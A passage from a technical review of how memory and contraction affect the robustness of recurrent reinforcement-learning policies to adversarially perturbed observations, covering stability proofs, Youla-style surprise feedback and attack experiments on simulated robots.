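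Forgetting can also worsen the ratio of signal to error, as in the earlier example of the one-number memory. Suppose the signal is +1 or −1, every corridor observation is 0, and the agent turns according to the sign of h_t = a·h_{t-1} + x_t. The adversary can perturb every observation, including the signal. The table shows the error per step below which the agent always turns the correct way.

| Weight a | Corridor of 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
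|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.014 | 0.000003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.043 | 0.0057 | 0.0000004 |
| 0.999 | 0.047 | 0.0094 | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |

The running sum, which never forgets, does best in every column. Yoshihara and colleagues acknowledge that as tasks depend more on long memory, the constraint is likely to reduce accuracy more and the recovery-time estimates are likely to get worse.

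### Forgetting more slowly

One response is to choose a rate ρ close to 1. To keep half of a signal after n steps, a one-number memory needs ρ = 2^(−1/n), which makes 1/(1 − ρ) about 1.44·n. For n = 1,000, the rate is 0.9993 and the long-run limit on the deviation is about 1,443·L·ε. With L = 1, a running sum's deviation can reach only 1,000·ε in 1,000 steps. The slowly forgetting memory has a clear advantage only in much longer episodes. After 100,000 steps, the running sum's deviation can be 100,000·ε, while the memory's limit is still about 1,443·ε.

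Some tests make slow forgetting difficult in practice. If an LSTM's forget gate can reach 0.99, the layer test in the 2023 paper by Bonassi, La Bella and colleagues requires the norm of the candidate's recurrent weights to be below 0.04. The units then barely influence one another's new content. RENs are less restrictive because they include every stable linear memory. A REN can keep one part of its memory at a rate of 0.9993 and let other parts fade quickly.

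The two-tank experiments support the idea that slower forgetting preserves accuracy. As Yoshihara and colleagues tightened the penalty's target for the largest eigenvalue from 0.9 to 0.5, recovery generally became faster and predictions less accurate. But the task had no distant signal to remember, so the experiments don't show whether slow forgetting is enough to preserve accuracy when a task depends on such a signal.

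### Contraction only in the states the agent visits

The definition of contraction requires all pairs of memories to approach each other. A T-maze agent only needs small errors to fade, while the memories for "left" and "right" stay apart. A single neuron can do this:

h_t = tanh(2·h_{t-1} + o_t)

When every observation is 0, this memory has two stable resting points, near +0.96 and −0.96. Close to either one, each step reduces a small error to about 17% of its size. The memory therefore contracts near each resting point, but not as a whole, because two copies at different resting points never meet.

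Suppose this neuron starts at 0 and receives the signal +1 with an error of −ε, so its memory becomes h = tanh(1 − ε). The worst the adversary can do next is lower every observation by ε. The memory won't fall if

tanh(2·h − ε) ≥ h

Applying the inverse of tanh to both sides gives 2·h − ε ≥ 1 − ε, so h must be at least 0.5. This holds for every ε up to 0.45. The agent therefore turns the correct way in a corridor of any length, even with errors of 0.45 at every step, whereas the running sum tolerates errors of only 0.001 per step over 1,000 steps.

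The drawback is that a single erroneous observation below about −1.92 moves the memory from the positive side to the negative side, where it stays. A contracting memory would recover from this error, but it would also forget the original signal.

Rounding a count to a whole number after every observation also removes errors below 0.5, but like the extracted controllers, it would remove small real changes too.

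Published conditions make only limited use of this idea. The LSTM tests cover only an invariant set of memories, which Yoshihara and colleagues shrink by repeated tightening. But the sets are symmetric around zero, so one that contains a memory for "left" near −0.96 also contains one for "right" near +0.96. A test over the whole set can't pass if the two stay apart. A proof for such an agent needs a separate invariant set around each resting point.

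### Tasks that need little long memory

Forgetting does no harm if later observations supply the information again. Suppose the car gets position readings y_t with errors of at most ε, and it knows that it moves v metres per step. It can update its estimate by

h_t = (1 − k)·(h_{t-1} + v) + k·y_t

where k is between 0 and 1. Any old error shrinks by a factor of 1 − k per step, and the reading errors never move the estimate by more than ε. The car's actual position is not something that fades. Two cars that start 100 metres apart and drive identically stay 100 metres apart. The estimate can forget its old errors because each new reading again depends on the true position.

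Revay and colleagues used a REN in this way to estimate the state of a simulated chemical reaction at 51 points along a line, from one measurement in the middle. When they ran the simulation from two different starting states without using the measurement, the results stayed apart. The REN's estimate started from a wrong state but quickly approached the true one.

Some research on stable recurrent models makes the broader claim that networks in practical use need little long memory. The results for physical systems are consistent with this:

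- The 2020 GRU study by Bonassi and colleagues modelled four connected water tanks, with only two of the levels measured. The network trained to satisfy the stability condition scored 97.05% on a measure of fit, compared with 97.21% for an unconstrained one. It needed 640 passes through the training data instead of 383.
- De Carli and colleagues modelled an oven that shrinks plastic film around packs of bottles. Their LSTM, trained to have ordinary input-to-state stability, did better than an LSTM trained without the stability penalty.
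- On the F-16 data, requiring contraction alone cost the REN no accuracy relative to an LSTM.

The effects of past inputs also fade in these systems. Water levels settle, ovens lose heat and vibrations die out, so a network that imitates them needs to retain little of the distant past. Bonassi and colleagues limit their finding of no accuracy loss to real systems that have the same stability property, which the T-maze and the tunnel lack. A limited search found no test of a network with guaranteed contraction on a task that depends on a signal from much earlier.

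## Stability guarantees for a forgetting policy in feedback

A contracting network forgets a false observation only if the observations that follow are the same as they would have been without it. In a closed loop they usually differ, and the error can re-enter the network's memory through the environment faster than it decays there.

### Two stable parts and an unstable loop

Suppose s_t is a room's temperature in degrees above normal. Left alone, the room loses half of any deviation at each step. A policy keeps a fading sum of its readings and cools the room by k times that sum:

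h_t = 0.5·h_{t-1} + s_t

s_{t+1} = 0.5·s_t − k·h_t

On its own, each part, including the policy's memory, halves any error at every step, whatever k is. With k = 1, the loop is also stable, and a deviation of 1 degree becomes −0.5, −0.25 and then 0.125. With k = 3, the loop is unstable because the policy overcorrects by more each time, and the same deviation becomes −2.5, 4.75 and then −8.9.

By the small-gain theorem, such a loop is contracting if both parts are contracting and their incremental gains multiply to less than 1. The room has a gain of 2 and the policy a gain of 2k, so this test passes only for k below 0.25. But the loop is stable for every positive k below 2.25. The test misses most of these values because it ignores the signs of the gains, so it doesn't account for the policy cooling the room when it is too hot.

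### Reacting only to surprises

The Youla construction avoids this limit by changing what the learned network receives. Youla and Kučera developed it for linear controllers in the 1970s. With a neural network, it works as follows:

1. Start from a base controller that is known to keep the environment stable.
2. Run a model of the environment, called an observer, alongside the real one. The observer receives the same actions and predicts each observation.
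3. Subtract the prediction from the actual observation. The difference is the surprise (control engineers call it the innovation).
4. Feed only the surprise to the learned network, and add the network's output to the base controller's action.

The room needs no base controller because it is stable by itself. If u_t is the heat the policy adds, the observer is x̂_{t+1} = 0.5·x̂_t + u_t. The prediction error e_t = s_t − x̂_t then satisfies

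e_{t+1} = 0.5·e_t

The action cancels out because it moves the room and the model equally. If the policy adds up prediction errors instead of temperatures, its memory fades as the errors fade, and the temperature then returns to normal, whether k is 3 or 1,000.

Stability keeps the effect of false readings bounded however long the attack lasts, but it doesn't make the effect small. If every reading can be wrong by 0.1, the surprise can reach 0.1, the memory 0.2, the cooling 0.6 and the temperature deviation 1.2 degrees. With k = 1,000, the deviation can reach 400 degrees.

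Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021), in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, proved the general result for linear environments with a known model. If the learned network is contracting and Lipschitz (it has a finite incremental gain), so is the closed loop. The converse also holds: every policy that gives such a loop can take this form, so the construction excludes none of them. The proof covers errors in the observations. Their total effect is at most

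g_0 + g_1·γ·g_2

times their size, measured over the whole run. Here g_0 is the gain of the loop with the base controller alone, g_2 is the gain from errors to surprises, γ is the network's gain, and g_1 is the gain from the network's output to the environment. For the room with k = 3, this gives 0 + 2·6·1 = 12, as above.

The cancellation depends on an accurate model. If the room keeps 70% of its deviation at each step while the observer assumes 50%, the prediction error follows e_{t+1} = 0.5·e_t + 0.2·s_t. The surprise now depends on the temperature, and therefore on past actions. With k = 3, the temperature swings grow by about 16% at each step, although the room would still settle if left alone. Pries and Ryll (2025) describe the same problem for a quadrotor drone in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* and conclude that the network needs a gain limit when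 the model is inexact. The small-gain test would limit the room's policy to a gain of 0.75, but its actual gain is 6.

### Attacks on a levitating ball and a pendulum

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)*, tested the construction on two simulated tasks with adversarially perturbed observations. In the first, an electromagnet had to hold a ball at a height of 5 cm, and the policy measured the ball's position and the coil current but not the ball's speed. In the second, a motor had to swing up and balance a pendulum attached to a rotating arm, and the policy measured only the angles.

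The learned network was a REN, with or without a limit on its gain. For comparison, the researchers trained an LSTM that read the raw observations and also added its output to a base controller. Without attacks, the two performed about equally well. The REN had the lower cost on the ball, and the LSTM did slightly better on the pendulum.

The attacker used gradient descent over ten steps at a time to find harmful changes to the measurements. The researchers recorded how large the changes had to be to move the ball by more than 1 cm on average, or the pendulum by more than 30 degrees. Lower gain limits generally made the policies harder to disrupt but worse at the task without an attack. On the pendulum, both the base controller and the LSTM were very sensitive to attacks.

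The lowest gain limit on the pendulum, 25, made the policy less robust again, possibly because a network with little influence leaves most of the control to the base controller, which was easy to attack. The comparison with the LSTM changes both the type of network and its input, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

The theorem in the 2023 paper does not cover these attacks because it assumes that every outside input, such as a target position, is known. Barbara and colleagues show with a small example that an unknown disturbance can destroy contraction.

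### Where the guarantee holds and where it fails

In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed which guarantees still hold under unknown disturbances. The table lists them for any contracting and Lipschitz network, given a suitable base controller and observer.

| Environment | Measurements | Unknown disturbances | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Part of the state | To the state and the readings | Contracting and Lipschitz |
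| Nonlinear | The whole state, exactly | To the state only | Contracting and Lipschitz |
| Nonlinear | Part of the state | None, and the observer starts from the true state | Contracting and Lipschitz |
| Nonlinear | Part of the state | To the state and the readings | Bounded deviation, but contraction can fail |

The second row does not apply when observations are perturbed, because it assumes that the agent measures the state exactly. For a nonlinear environment with an observation adversary, the last row applies instead.

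The counterexample for that row needs only one number for the environment and one for the observer:

x_{t+1} = 0.5·|x_t| + u_t + w_t

x̂_{t+1} = 0.5·|x̂_t| + u_t

u_t = min(2.5 − 5·(x_t − x̂_t), 0)

The last line is the learned part. It has no memory, so it is trivially contracting. Without the disturbance w_t, runs from different starts approach each other, but with w_t = 2 at every step, they can stay apart. For example, if x starts at 0 and x̂ at −1, x settles near −1.44, but if x starts at −1 and x̂ at 0, x cycles forever through values near 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3.

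Subtracting the first two lines shows why:

e_{t+1} = 0.5·|x̂_t + e_t| − 0.5·|x̂_t| + w_t

The terms with x̂_t don't cancel here, as they would in a linear environment, so the prediction error depends on x̂_t. Because x̂_t depends on past actions, the surprise is again part of a feedback loop. False readings alone can cause the same failure if the observer uses them to correct its estimate, because they then disturb the estimate much as w_t disturbs the state.

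Whatever the network does, the size of the prediction error is at most half its previous size plus 2, so in the long run it is at most 4. The action must then lie between −17.5 and 0, which keeps x within 31 of zero.

Barbara and colleagues prove a general version of this bound and call the property d-tube contraction. If two runs have the same known inputs and the same disturbances, the distance D_t between their full states satisfies

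D_t ≤ κ·α^t + c·(largest disturbance so far)

where α is below 1 and κ depends on the starting states. Contraction would require the second term to be zero. The paper proves a matching property for runs with different disturbances. An attacked run ends up in a tube around the undisturbed run, with a radius proportional to the size of the attack.

The bound is less useful if the environment is already noisy, because the tube's radius depends on all the disturbances together, not just the adversary's. For a drone in strong wind, the theorem allows a tiny false reading to change the flight path by as much as the wind could. The counterexample shows that such large effects can occur, since an arbitrarily small difference near the boundary between its two outcomes can decide which one follows.

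Limiting the network's gain restores full contraction. By the small-gain theorem, the network's gain times the gain from its output to the surprise has to be less than 1. Reading surprises instead of raw observations still helps, because actions affect surprises less. In a test on a cart that balances a pole, the settings in the 2025 paper allowed the network over 200 times as much gain when it read surprises as when it read raw observations.

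### Instability after the training horizon

A contracting network that reads raw observations can appear to stabilise a system during training but fail in longer runs. Barbara and colleagues showed this in 2025 using RENs on a linear problem whose best controllers are close to unstable ones. The system eventually diverged under RENs that read raw observations, but remained stable throughout under RENs that read surprises.

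On the cart and pole, the researchers varied the pole's mass between 0.14 and 0.35 kg. An LSTM that received raw observations failed in long runs with light poles, while a gain-limited REN that received surprises was stable over the whole range. The 2025 experiments used only random sensor noise, so they don't test the tube bound against an adversary.

### Checking the network and environment together

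*Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2021) constrains the recurrent policy directly, without an observer. It combines the environment's state and the policy's hidden state into one vector and requires that vector's weighted distance from zero to shrink by a fixed factor ρ at every step. After each training update, the method moves the weights to the nearest values that satisfy a convex version of this condition. This step requires solving a semidefinite program, but only during training.

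The environment must be linear and known, or linear plus an unknown but bounded part. In six tasks, including a power grid, the constrained policies brought the system back to its target. With policies from ordinary training, the system diverged for some starting states in every task except vehicle steering, where it was stable without control.

The theorems assume exact readings. But for a known linear environment, the long-run limit L·ε/(1 − ρ) from the previous section also applies to the combined vector's distance from zero. Here L is the most that a reading error of 1 can move the vector in one step. The condition also makes the hidden state return to zero, so the policy can't store a signal indefinitely.

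### ContractionPPO

*ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) trains a memoryless policy with a penalty instead of a hard constraint. The policy makes a four-legged robot do a handstand on a moving platform. Because the policy has no hidden state, the guarantee concerns the robot's motion. A second network learns a measure of distance between robot states, and the penalty applies wherever that distance shrinks too slowly. The deployed robot doesn't need the second network.

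The intended guarantee applies only if the robot never leaves the states that training covered. The paper describes the policy as robust to observation noise, but its theorems allow disturbances only to the robot's dynamics.

The proof of the main theorem also contains a sign error. For the certificate to hold, the sum of several non-negative terms and the desired contraction rate must be negative, but the final formula subtracts the rate instead of adding it. As printed, the condition would certify the diverging system dx/dt = x as contracting at a rate of 3. With the correct sign, the sum can never be negative, so the condition cannot certify any system.

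The experiments are still evidence that the penalty helps. The results table lists no failures in 2,500 episodes with the penalty and a 99% failure rate with ordinary training, although the text gives these rates as 10% and 89%. In a wind tunnel, the robot stayed within 0.8 metres of its starting point at wind speeds of up to 9.6 metres per second, without having trained in such wind.

### Bounding only the memory

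*BoBDeLaN* (Schulze, Shenoy and colleagues, 2026) guarantees less but explicitly covers measurement errors. Its robot arm picks up objects of unknown weight. A recurrent network summarises recent measurements in a short vector, the context, and a learned model uses this vector to predict the torques the arm needs. A planner then chooses the movements. The recurrent network is a REN with a gain limit of 0.5, and a filter in front of it weakens rapid changes in the measurements.

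The change in the context is at most half the size of the filtered measurement error, and this bound holds without a model of the arm. A similar bound covers the torque predictions if the learned model is Lipschitz in the context, but only for a fixed movement. Schulze and colleagues state that neither bound guarantees stability or accurate tracking in the closed loop.

In a test on a real arm, they added errors at 5 and 10 cycles per second to the torque signals. The speed error, as a percentage of a standard controller's, rose from 88% to 116% with the REN and from 149% to 665% with an LSTM that used the same filter. Without the added errors, the LSTM tracked positions more accurately than the REN.

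These conditions favoured the filter. With its cutoff at 2 cycles per second, it lets through about 14% of an error at 5 cycles per second and 4% at 10. A constant error passes at full strength, so an adversary who knows the design would change the readings slowly, though the gain limit would still apply.

### Deviation, action and safety

| Work | Assumptions about the environment | Observation errors in the proof | Promise |
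|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Known linear model | Yes | Bounded deviation, and old errors fade |
| Barbara and colleagues, 2023 | Known nonlinear model, no unknown disturbances | No | Different starts converge |
| Barbara and colleagues, 2025 | Known nonlinear model | Yes | Bounded deviation |
| Gu and colleagues | Linear model plus a bounded unknown part | No | Return to the target |
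| Zinage and colleagues | Smooth dynamics, within the states covered in training | No | Bounded deviation, but the proof fails |
| Schulze and colleagues | None for the context bound | Yes | Bounded change in the context, not in the arm's motion |

None of these methods guarantees an unchanged action, but a bound on the deviation can still prove safety if the clean path stays far enough from unsafe states. For example, if an attack can move a robot by at most 0.3 metres and its clean path stays at least 0.5 metres from every wall, the robot can't hit one. The designer needs to know the bound's value for this, not just that it is finite.

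The Lipschitz conditions also rule out policies that choose between separate actions, such as turning left or right, because an arbitrarily small error in the reading can switch the action near the point where the choice changes.

No policy can make the whole loop contract in the T-maze, because the correct turn is part of the environment's state, and two episodes with different correct turns keep that difference to the end.

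## Experiments that attack agents with and without memory

The proofs so far cover short runs, small networks or policies with a special structure. For an ordinary LSTM agent that controls a robot for 1,000 steps, most of the evidence comes from attacking it and recording the reward. In theory, memory could make an agent more or less robust. The agent can notice patterns in false observations, as Kaplowitz and colleagues argue, but errors can also accumulate in its memory.

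### LSTM and memoryless agents under the same attacks

In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained memoryless and LSTM policies on four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant. The adversary could change every number in every observation by up to 0.05 in Walker2d, 0.075 in Hopper, and 0.15 in Ant and HalfCheetah.

Training the same kind of agent twice can give very different results, so the researchers trained 21 agents for each setting. They ranked the agents by their lowest reward under four of the attacks that need less compute and kept the median one. They then attacked this agent with hundreds of adversaries of six types, including 100 to 200 trained by reinforcement learning. Its final score is its average reward over 50 episodes under the most damaging attack.

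Some of the agents had ordinary training. For others, training alternated between the agent and a learned adversary, each improving against the latest version of the other.

| Task | Ordinary training, memoryless | Ordinary training, LSTM | Adversarial training, memoryless | Adversarial training, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 |
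| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 |

Memory gives little protection with ordinary training. Both Hopper agents score over 3,000 without an attack and lose about three quarters or more of that score under attack, and in HalfCheetah the LSTM agent does worse than the memoryless one. With adversarial training, the LSTM agent scores higher in all four tasks. One plausible reason is that ordinary training includes no false observations, so the agent has no incentive to learn to check observations against its memory.

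### How much of the gain comes from memory

The adversarially trained LSTM agents also earn more reward than the memoryless ones without an attack, which explains part of their lead under attack. Under the worst attack, the LSTM agent keeps a smaller share of its normal reward than the memoryless agent in Hopper (35% versus 38%), but a larger share in HalfCheetah (43% versus 40%), Walker2d (82% versus 71%) and Ant (13% versus 1%).

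The HalfCheetah difference of 315 is too small to interpret because rewards vary so much between episodes that its standard error is about 360. Which agent scores higher also depends on the attack. Under the learned adversaries, the memoryless agent scores 2,709 and the LSTM agent scores 2,485. But under an attack that searches for observations leading to low-value actions, the memoryless agent scores 2,170 and the LSTM agent scores 3,458.

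In the other three tasks, the lead is much larger than the variation between episodes. But each score describes a single agent, and the published figures don't show how much the other 20 agents differed from it. Robustness can also change a lot during a single training run. An LSTM agent in Hopper scored 3,181 under the value-based attack after 80% of its training and 2,244 at the end. The researchers also tried fewer training settings for LSTM agents than for memoryless ones, which may have made the LSTM agents perform worse than they could have.

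A smoothness penalty often made more difference than memory. It discourages the policy from changing its action much when the observation changes slightly.

| Task | Memoryless, penalty only | LSTM, adversarial training only | LSTM, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 2,908 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Ant | 2,511 | 716 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

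In Ant, replacing the memoryless network with an LSTM raises the adversarially trained agent's score by about 700, and adding the penalty raises it by about 3,000 more. In Walker2d, the penalty adds almost nothing. The paper includes no memoryless agent with both adversarial training and the penalty, so its results don't show how much of the best agents' robustness depends on memory.

The penalty needs an estimate of the largest change an allowed perturbation can cause. For memoryless networks, convex relaxation can give a guaranteed bound on this change. Zhang and colleagues found that relaxations of LSTMs took a lot of computation, so they used two steps of a gradient search with added random noise instead. This search can miss the worst perturbation, and the resulting agents have no certificate. The score of 3,765 in Ant is only the lowest that hundreds of adversaries reached.

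### What the adversary knows about the agent's memory

The worst-case adversary for a recurrent agent needs both the environment's true state and the agent's hidden state. The learned adversaries of 2021 received only the true state. Those used against LSTM agents had their own LSTM but had to learn to track the agent's memory from rewards alone.

An attacker needs only the true state to find the worst attack on a memoryless agent, so the comparison is biased in favour of the LSTM agents, whose real worst case may be further below the published score. The size of this bias is unknown and depends on the agent. It would be small for the running-sum agent, where the same error works at every step, and larger for the car that compares its last two readings.

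*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested five attacks on four versions of Dreamer across 20 simulated control tasks. Dreamer is an agent that learns a recurrent model of its environment and chooses actions from that model's hidden state, to which the attacker had full access. One attack aims to make the hidden state drift. Others target the action, the agent's estimate of future reward or the consistency of the recurrent model. Attacks on these internal quantities could do as much damage as attacks on the action, and perturbations early in an episode or at frequent intervals were especially harmful.

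Early perturbations could cause lasting damage because their effects accumulate in the agent's memory. They could also cause an early mistake that knocks a robot over, which would hurt a memoryless agent just as much. All four agents in the study were recurrent, so there was no memoryless agent for comparison.

Unlike the 2021 attacks, these choose each perturbation for its effect on the current step's objective, so they don't learn to prepare an attack over many steps. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning and given the agent's hidden state would be a stronger test than either kind of attack.

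### Stronger attackers and memoryless rivals

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) used the same four robots in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*. They retrained earlier defences based on PPO, the learning algorithm of the 2021 study, and used the LSTM version wherever the published code included one. They compared these with memoryless agents based on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience.

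Their own defence trains the agent against an adversary derived from the agent's estimates of future reward, so the adversary needs no separate reinforcement learning. For each setting, they kept the median of eight agents and trained about seventy adversaries to find the strongest. The table gives the lowest average reward over 20 episodes.

| Task | LSTM, smoothness penalty | LSTM, adversarial training | Memoryless, ordinary SAC | Memoryless, new SAC defence |
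|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,528 | 1,806 | 2,979 | 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 281 | 2,359 | 337 | 4,981 |
| Ant | 3,196 | 2,408 | −1,953 | 2,757 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,839 | 3,504 | −51 | 3,584 |

(The agents in the second and fourth columns also had a smoothness penalty, except in Walker2d.)

The new memoryless agents beat both kinds of LSTM agent in every task except Ant, though only narrowly in HalfCheetah. In Hopper, even a memoryless SAC agent with no robust training did far better than the LSTM agents. Agents therefore don't need memory to do well against these attacks. The two groups also differ in learning algorithm, network size and length of training, so the experiment doesn't show that memory is harmful. The study didn't include a recurrent SAC agent, which would have helped to separate these effects.

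How robust the Walker2d LSTM agent appears depends heavily on the attacker. It earned 4,323 without an attack and at least 3,967 under every older type of attack, including adversaries trained with PPO, but adversaries trained with SAC cut its reward to 281. If the researchers had used only the older attacks, this agent would have looked like the most robust LSTM agent in the task.

The SAC adversaries used the same settings as the SAC agents, which have no recurrent layer. They apparently did more damage without memory than the earlier adversaries did. This partly fills a gap in the 2021 study, which did not test a memoryless learned adversary against LSTM agents. It suggests that the adversary's learning algorithm can matter more than its ability to track the agent's memory.

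### False observations that agree with one another

The attack in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* tests more directly whether history helps an agent recognise a false image. It has two versions. The first generates each false image from the true history, so the image may contradict what the agent saw before. The second generates it from the false images the agent has already received, so the sequence stays consistent. In a driving example, the first version removes a pedestrian from the road ahead, while the second shows the car already past the crossing.

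Two of the defences in the table use recent history. DMBP uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the true image from the observed history. DP-DQN, the diffusion defence of Sun and Zheng, uses a history of four steps here. The other three defences change how the agent trains instead of reconstructing images. The table gives rewards in the game Freeway and the driving simulator AirSim, averaged over 10 runs with an attack at every step. Without an attack, an ordinary agent earns 34.1 in Freeway and 40.3 in AirSim.

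| Defence | Freeway, images based on true history | Freeway, images based on false history | AirSim, true history | AirSim, false history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN (uses history) | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP (uses history) | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

When the false images come from the true history, the defences that use history outperform the others, by a wide margin in AirSim. They lose most of this advantage when the false images are consistent with one another, and DP-DQN drops to last place in Freeway. Under conventional attacks that changed each pixel by up to 15/255, DP-DQN had scored at least 28.5 in Freeway.

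The same thing happened to the agent on the line of cells, which could use its memory to detect conflicting readings but not a constant error. Memory does not help an agent detect an attack if the false observations are consistent over time.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because both history-based defences also contain a diffusion model and the other three don't. The attack also has no numerical limit on the size of each change, so a certificate for a fixed ε gives no guarantee against it.

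### Linear and gated memory under random noise

In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, Fan and Obst (2026) varied an agent's memory and kept almost everything else about it the same. The agent is a simulated robot arm that defends an air-hockey goal. It sees the puck for five steps, then loses sight of it for up to 25 steps, or half a second. Many of the test shots come in pairs that look the same when the puck disappears but head for opposite sides of the goal, so the arm needs earlier observations to tell which way to move.

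The agents learned to imitate a Dreamer agent that handles this task well. After 20 steps without seeing the puck, a memoryless agent saved 44% of shots, an agent with a ten-step window 86%, and agents with a GRU or a linear memory about 98%.

A further test added random errors with a standard deviation of 5 mm to the visible puck positions, without retraining. With the same 20-step gap, the linear memory saved 98.5% of shots and the GRU 92.9%. The 95% interval for the difference is 2.8 to 9.0 percentage points. A linear memory with a small nonlinear part saved 94.5%. When the puck stayed visible, all three saved about 98% or more.

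Each unit of the linear memory multiplies its old value by a learned weight between −1 and 1, so two copies of the memory that receive the same inputs move closer together. The GRU doesn't guarantee this contraction. That difference might explain the result, but Fan and Obst say their experiments don't identify the cause. The test shows that a contracting memory can carry useful information across a gap of 20 steps.

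Random noise is a milder test than an adversary with a similar error size. Suppose the defender fits a straight line to the five visible positions and projects it 20 steps ahead. Random errors with a standard deviation of 5 mm in each position give the prediction a standard deviation of 35 mm. An adversary who can change each position by at most 5 mm can move the prediction by 67 mm by lowering the first two positions and raising the last three.

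Noise tests can also make a weak agent look robust. *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions* (Rodić, 2025) compared PPO agents with and without an LSTM on the pole-balancing task. As the noise increased, the memoryless agent's reward fell from nearly 500 to about 160. The LSTM agent kept a larger share of its reward, staying at roughly 270 to 290, but it was much worse at balancing the pole to begin with. In this version of the task, the agent observes the speeds of the cart and pole, so it doesn't need memory to do well.

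### An upper bound on robustness

The agent's lowest reward under the attacks tried is an upper bound on its worst-case reward. A low value proves that the agent is vulnerable, but a high value may only mean that the search missed a stronger attack. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2022) notes that hand-designed attacks may not find the strongest adversary, and that training one by reinforcement learning may become intractable when the state is large. An agent's memory makes the state even larger.

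In the 2021 Walker2d test, the LSTM agent's worst-case reward is at most about 3,219 and the memoryless agent's is at most about 2,213. These upper bounds don't establish which agent is more robust, because the LSTM agent's worst case could still be lower if its strongest adversary is harder to find.

Even the upper bound is an estimate, because each attack's score is an average over a limited number of episodes. The lowest of several hundred such averages is likely to be low partly by chance. Rerunning the lowest-scoring attack on new episodes would remove this bias.

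A certificate would supply the missing lower bound, but current methods can't provide a useful one for attacks of this size. Nakanishi and colleagues scale the budget by the normal spread of each observed number. In HalfCheetah, changing 17 numbers by 0.15 at each of 1,000 steps uses a total budget of

0.15 × √17 × √1,000 ≈ 19.6

With 10,000 test episodes, policy smoothing can certify a 50% success rate only if the total budget is at most 3.4 times the standard deviation of the noise. The agent would therefore have to act on observations with noise nearly six times as large as their normal spread.

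## Experiments that perturb one observation and follow its effects

An attack on a running agent can do lasting damage through the agent's memory or through a single wrong action that changes what happens afterwards. To isolate the effect of memory, researchers can record an episode, alter one observation in the recording and run the policy over it again, keeping all other inputs at their recorded values. If the policy selects a different action 50 steps later, the difference must have come through its memory.

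### A small example of a delayed effect

Suppose the car with the running-sum memory, which turns once its sum reaches 1, receives a clean observation of 0.15 at every step. An adversary adds 0.1 to only the first observation.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean memory | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Memory after the false observation | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
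| Clean action | straight | straight | straight | straight | straight | straight | turn |
| Action after the false observation | straight | straight | straight | straight | straight | **turn** | turn |

Perturbing an observation and checking only the action at the same step would make this error look harmless. The car turns too early at step 6, but the observation at that step is correct, so examining only that step would not reveal the cause.

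The investigator could instead rerun the recording and restore one earlier observation at a time. Restoring the first observation removes the early turn. This method can fail when there are several errors. If the adversary adds 0.1 to each of the first two observations, the car still turns at step 6 when the investigator restores only one of them, so neither error appears to cause the turn.

The delay can be much longer. In the T-maze, an agent that misreads the signal at the start walks down the corridor correctly and makes its first mistake at the junction, where it turns the wrong way.

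### Effects that last without any memory

The recording matters because an error can also persist through the environment. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) made one tiny change to the true state of simulated robots and let the policy continue in closed loop. One test changed the torso angle of a walking robot by 0.0005 degrees. Although the policy was memoryless, the altered runs separated clearly after about 50 steps and earned very different total rewards.

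The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two nearby runs move apart. In four harder tasks, it was positive for two memoryless algorithms and for the recurrent agent Dreamer V3. In three simpler tasks, runs with the memoryless policies came back together, but Dreamer's did not. Memory might explain that difference, but Dreamer also learns differently.

A single false observation can start the same process by changing one action slightly.

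### Recall density and value smearing

Wang and colleagues used recorded episodes in their study of POPGym Arcade, a set of ten games that each come in two versions. The two versions have the same rules, rewards and image size, but one hides information. In BattleShip, for example, the full version marks the result of every earlier shot, while the partial version shows only the square under the cursor. In the full version, the correct value of each action depends only on the current image, so any influence from older images is a mistake.

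The researchers trained agents with seven kinds of memory:

- a GRU and a simplified version of it, the MinGRU
- a linear recurrent unit (LRU)
- an ordinary transformer and a linear transformer
- a Gated Delta Network, which stores information in a matrix that it corrects at each step
- a test-time training model, whose memory is a set of weights that it keeps training as it runs.

The experiments used five random seeds and mainly a simple form of Q-learning. Each network had a direct path around its memory, so it could act on the current image alone when that was enough.

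Every kind of memory lowered the average reward on the fully observable games compared with a memoryless network. Reward on the partially observable games can obscure this drop. The Gated Delta Network and the MinGRU scored almost the same there, 0.469 and 0.471, but the Gated Delta Network lost 0.090 less than the MinGRU when information was hidden and 0.091 more from having a memory.

To measure how much each old observation matters, the researchers calculated how strongly the action scores at the end of a trajectory respond to small changes in each earlier image:

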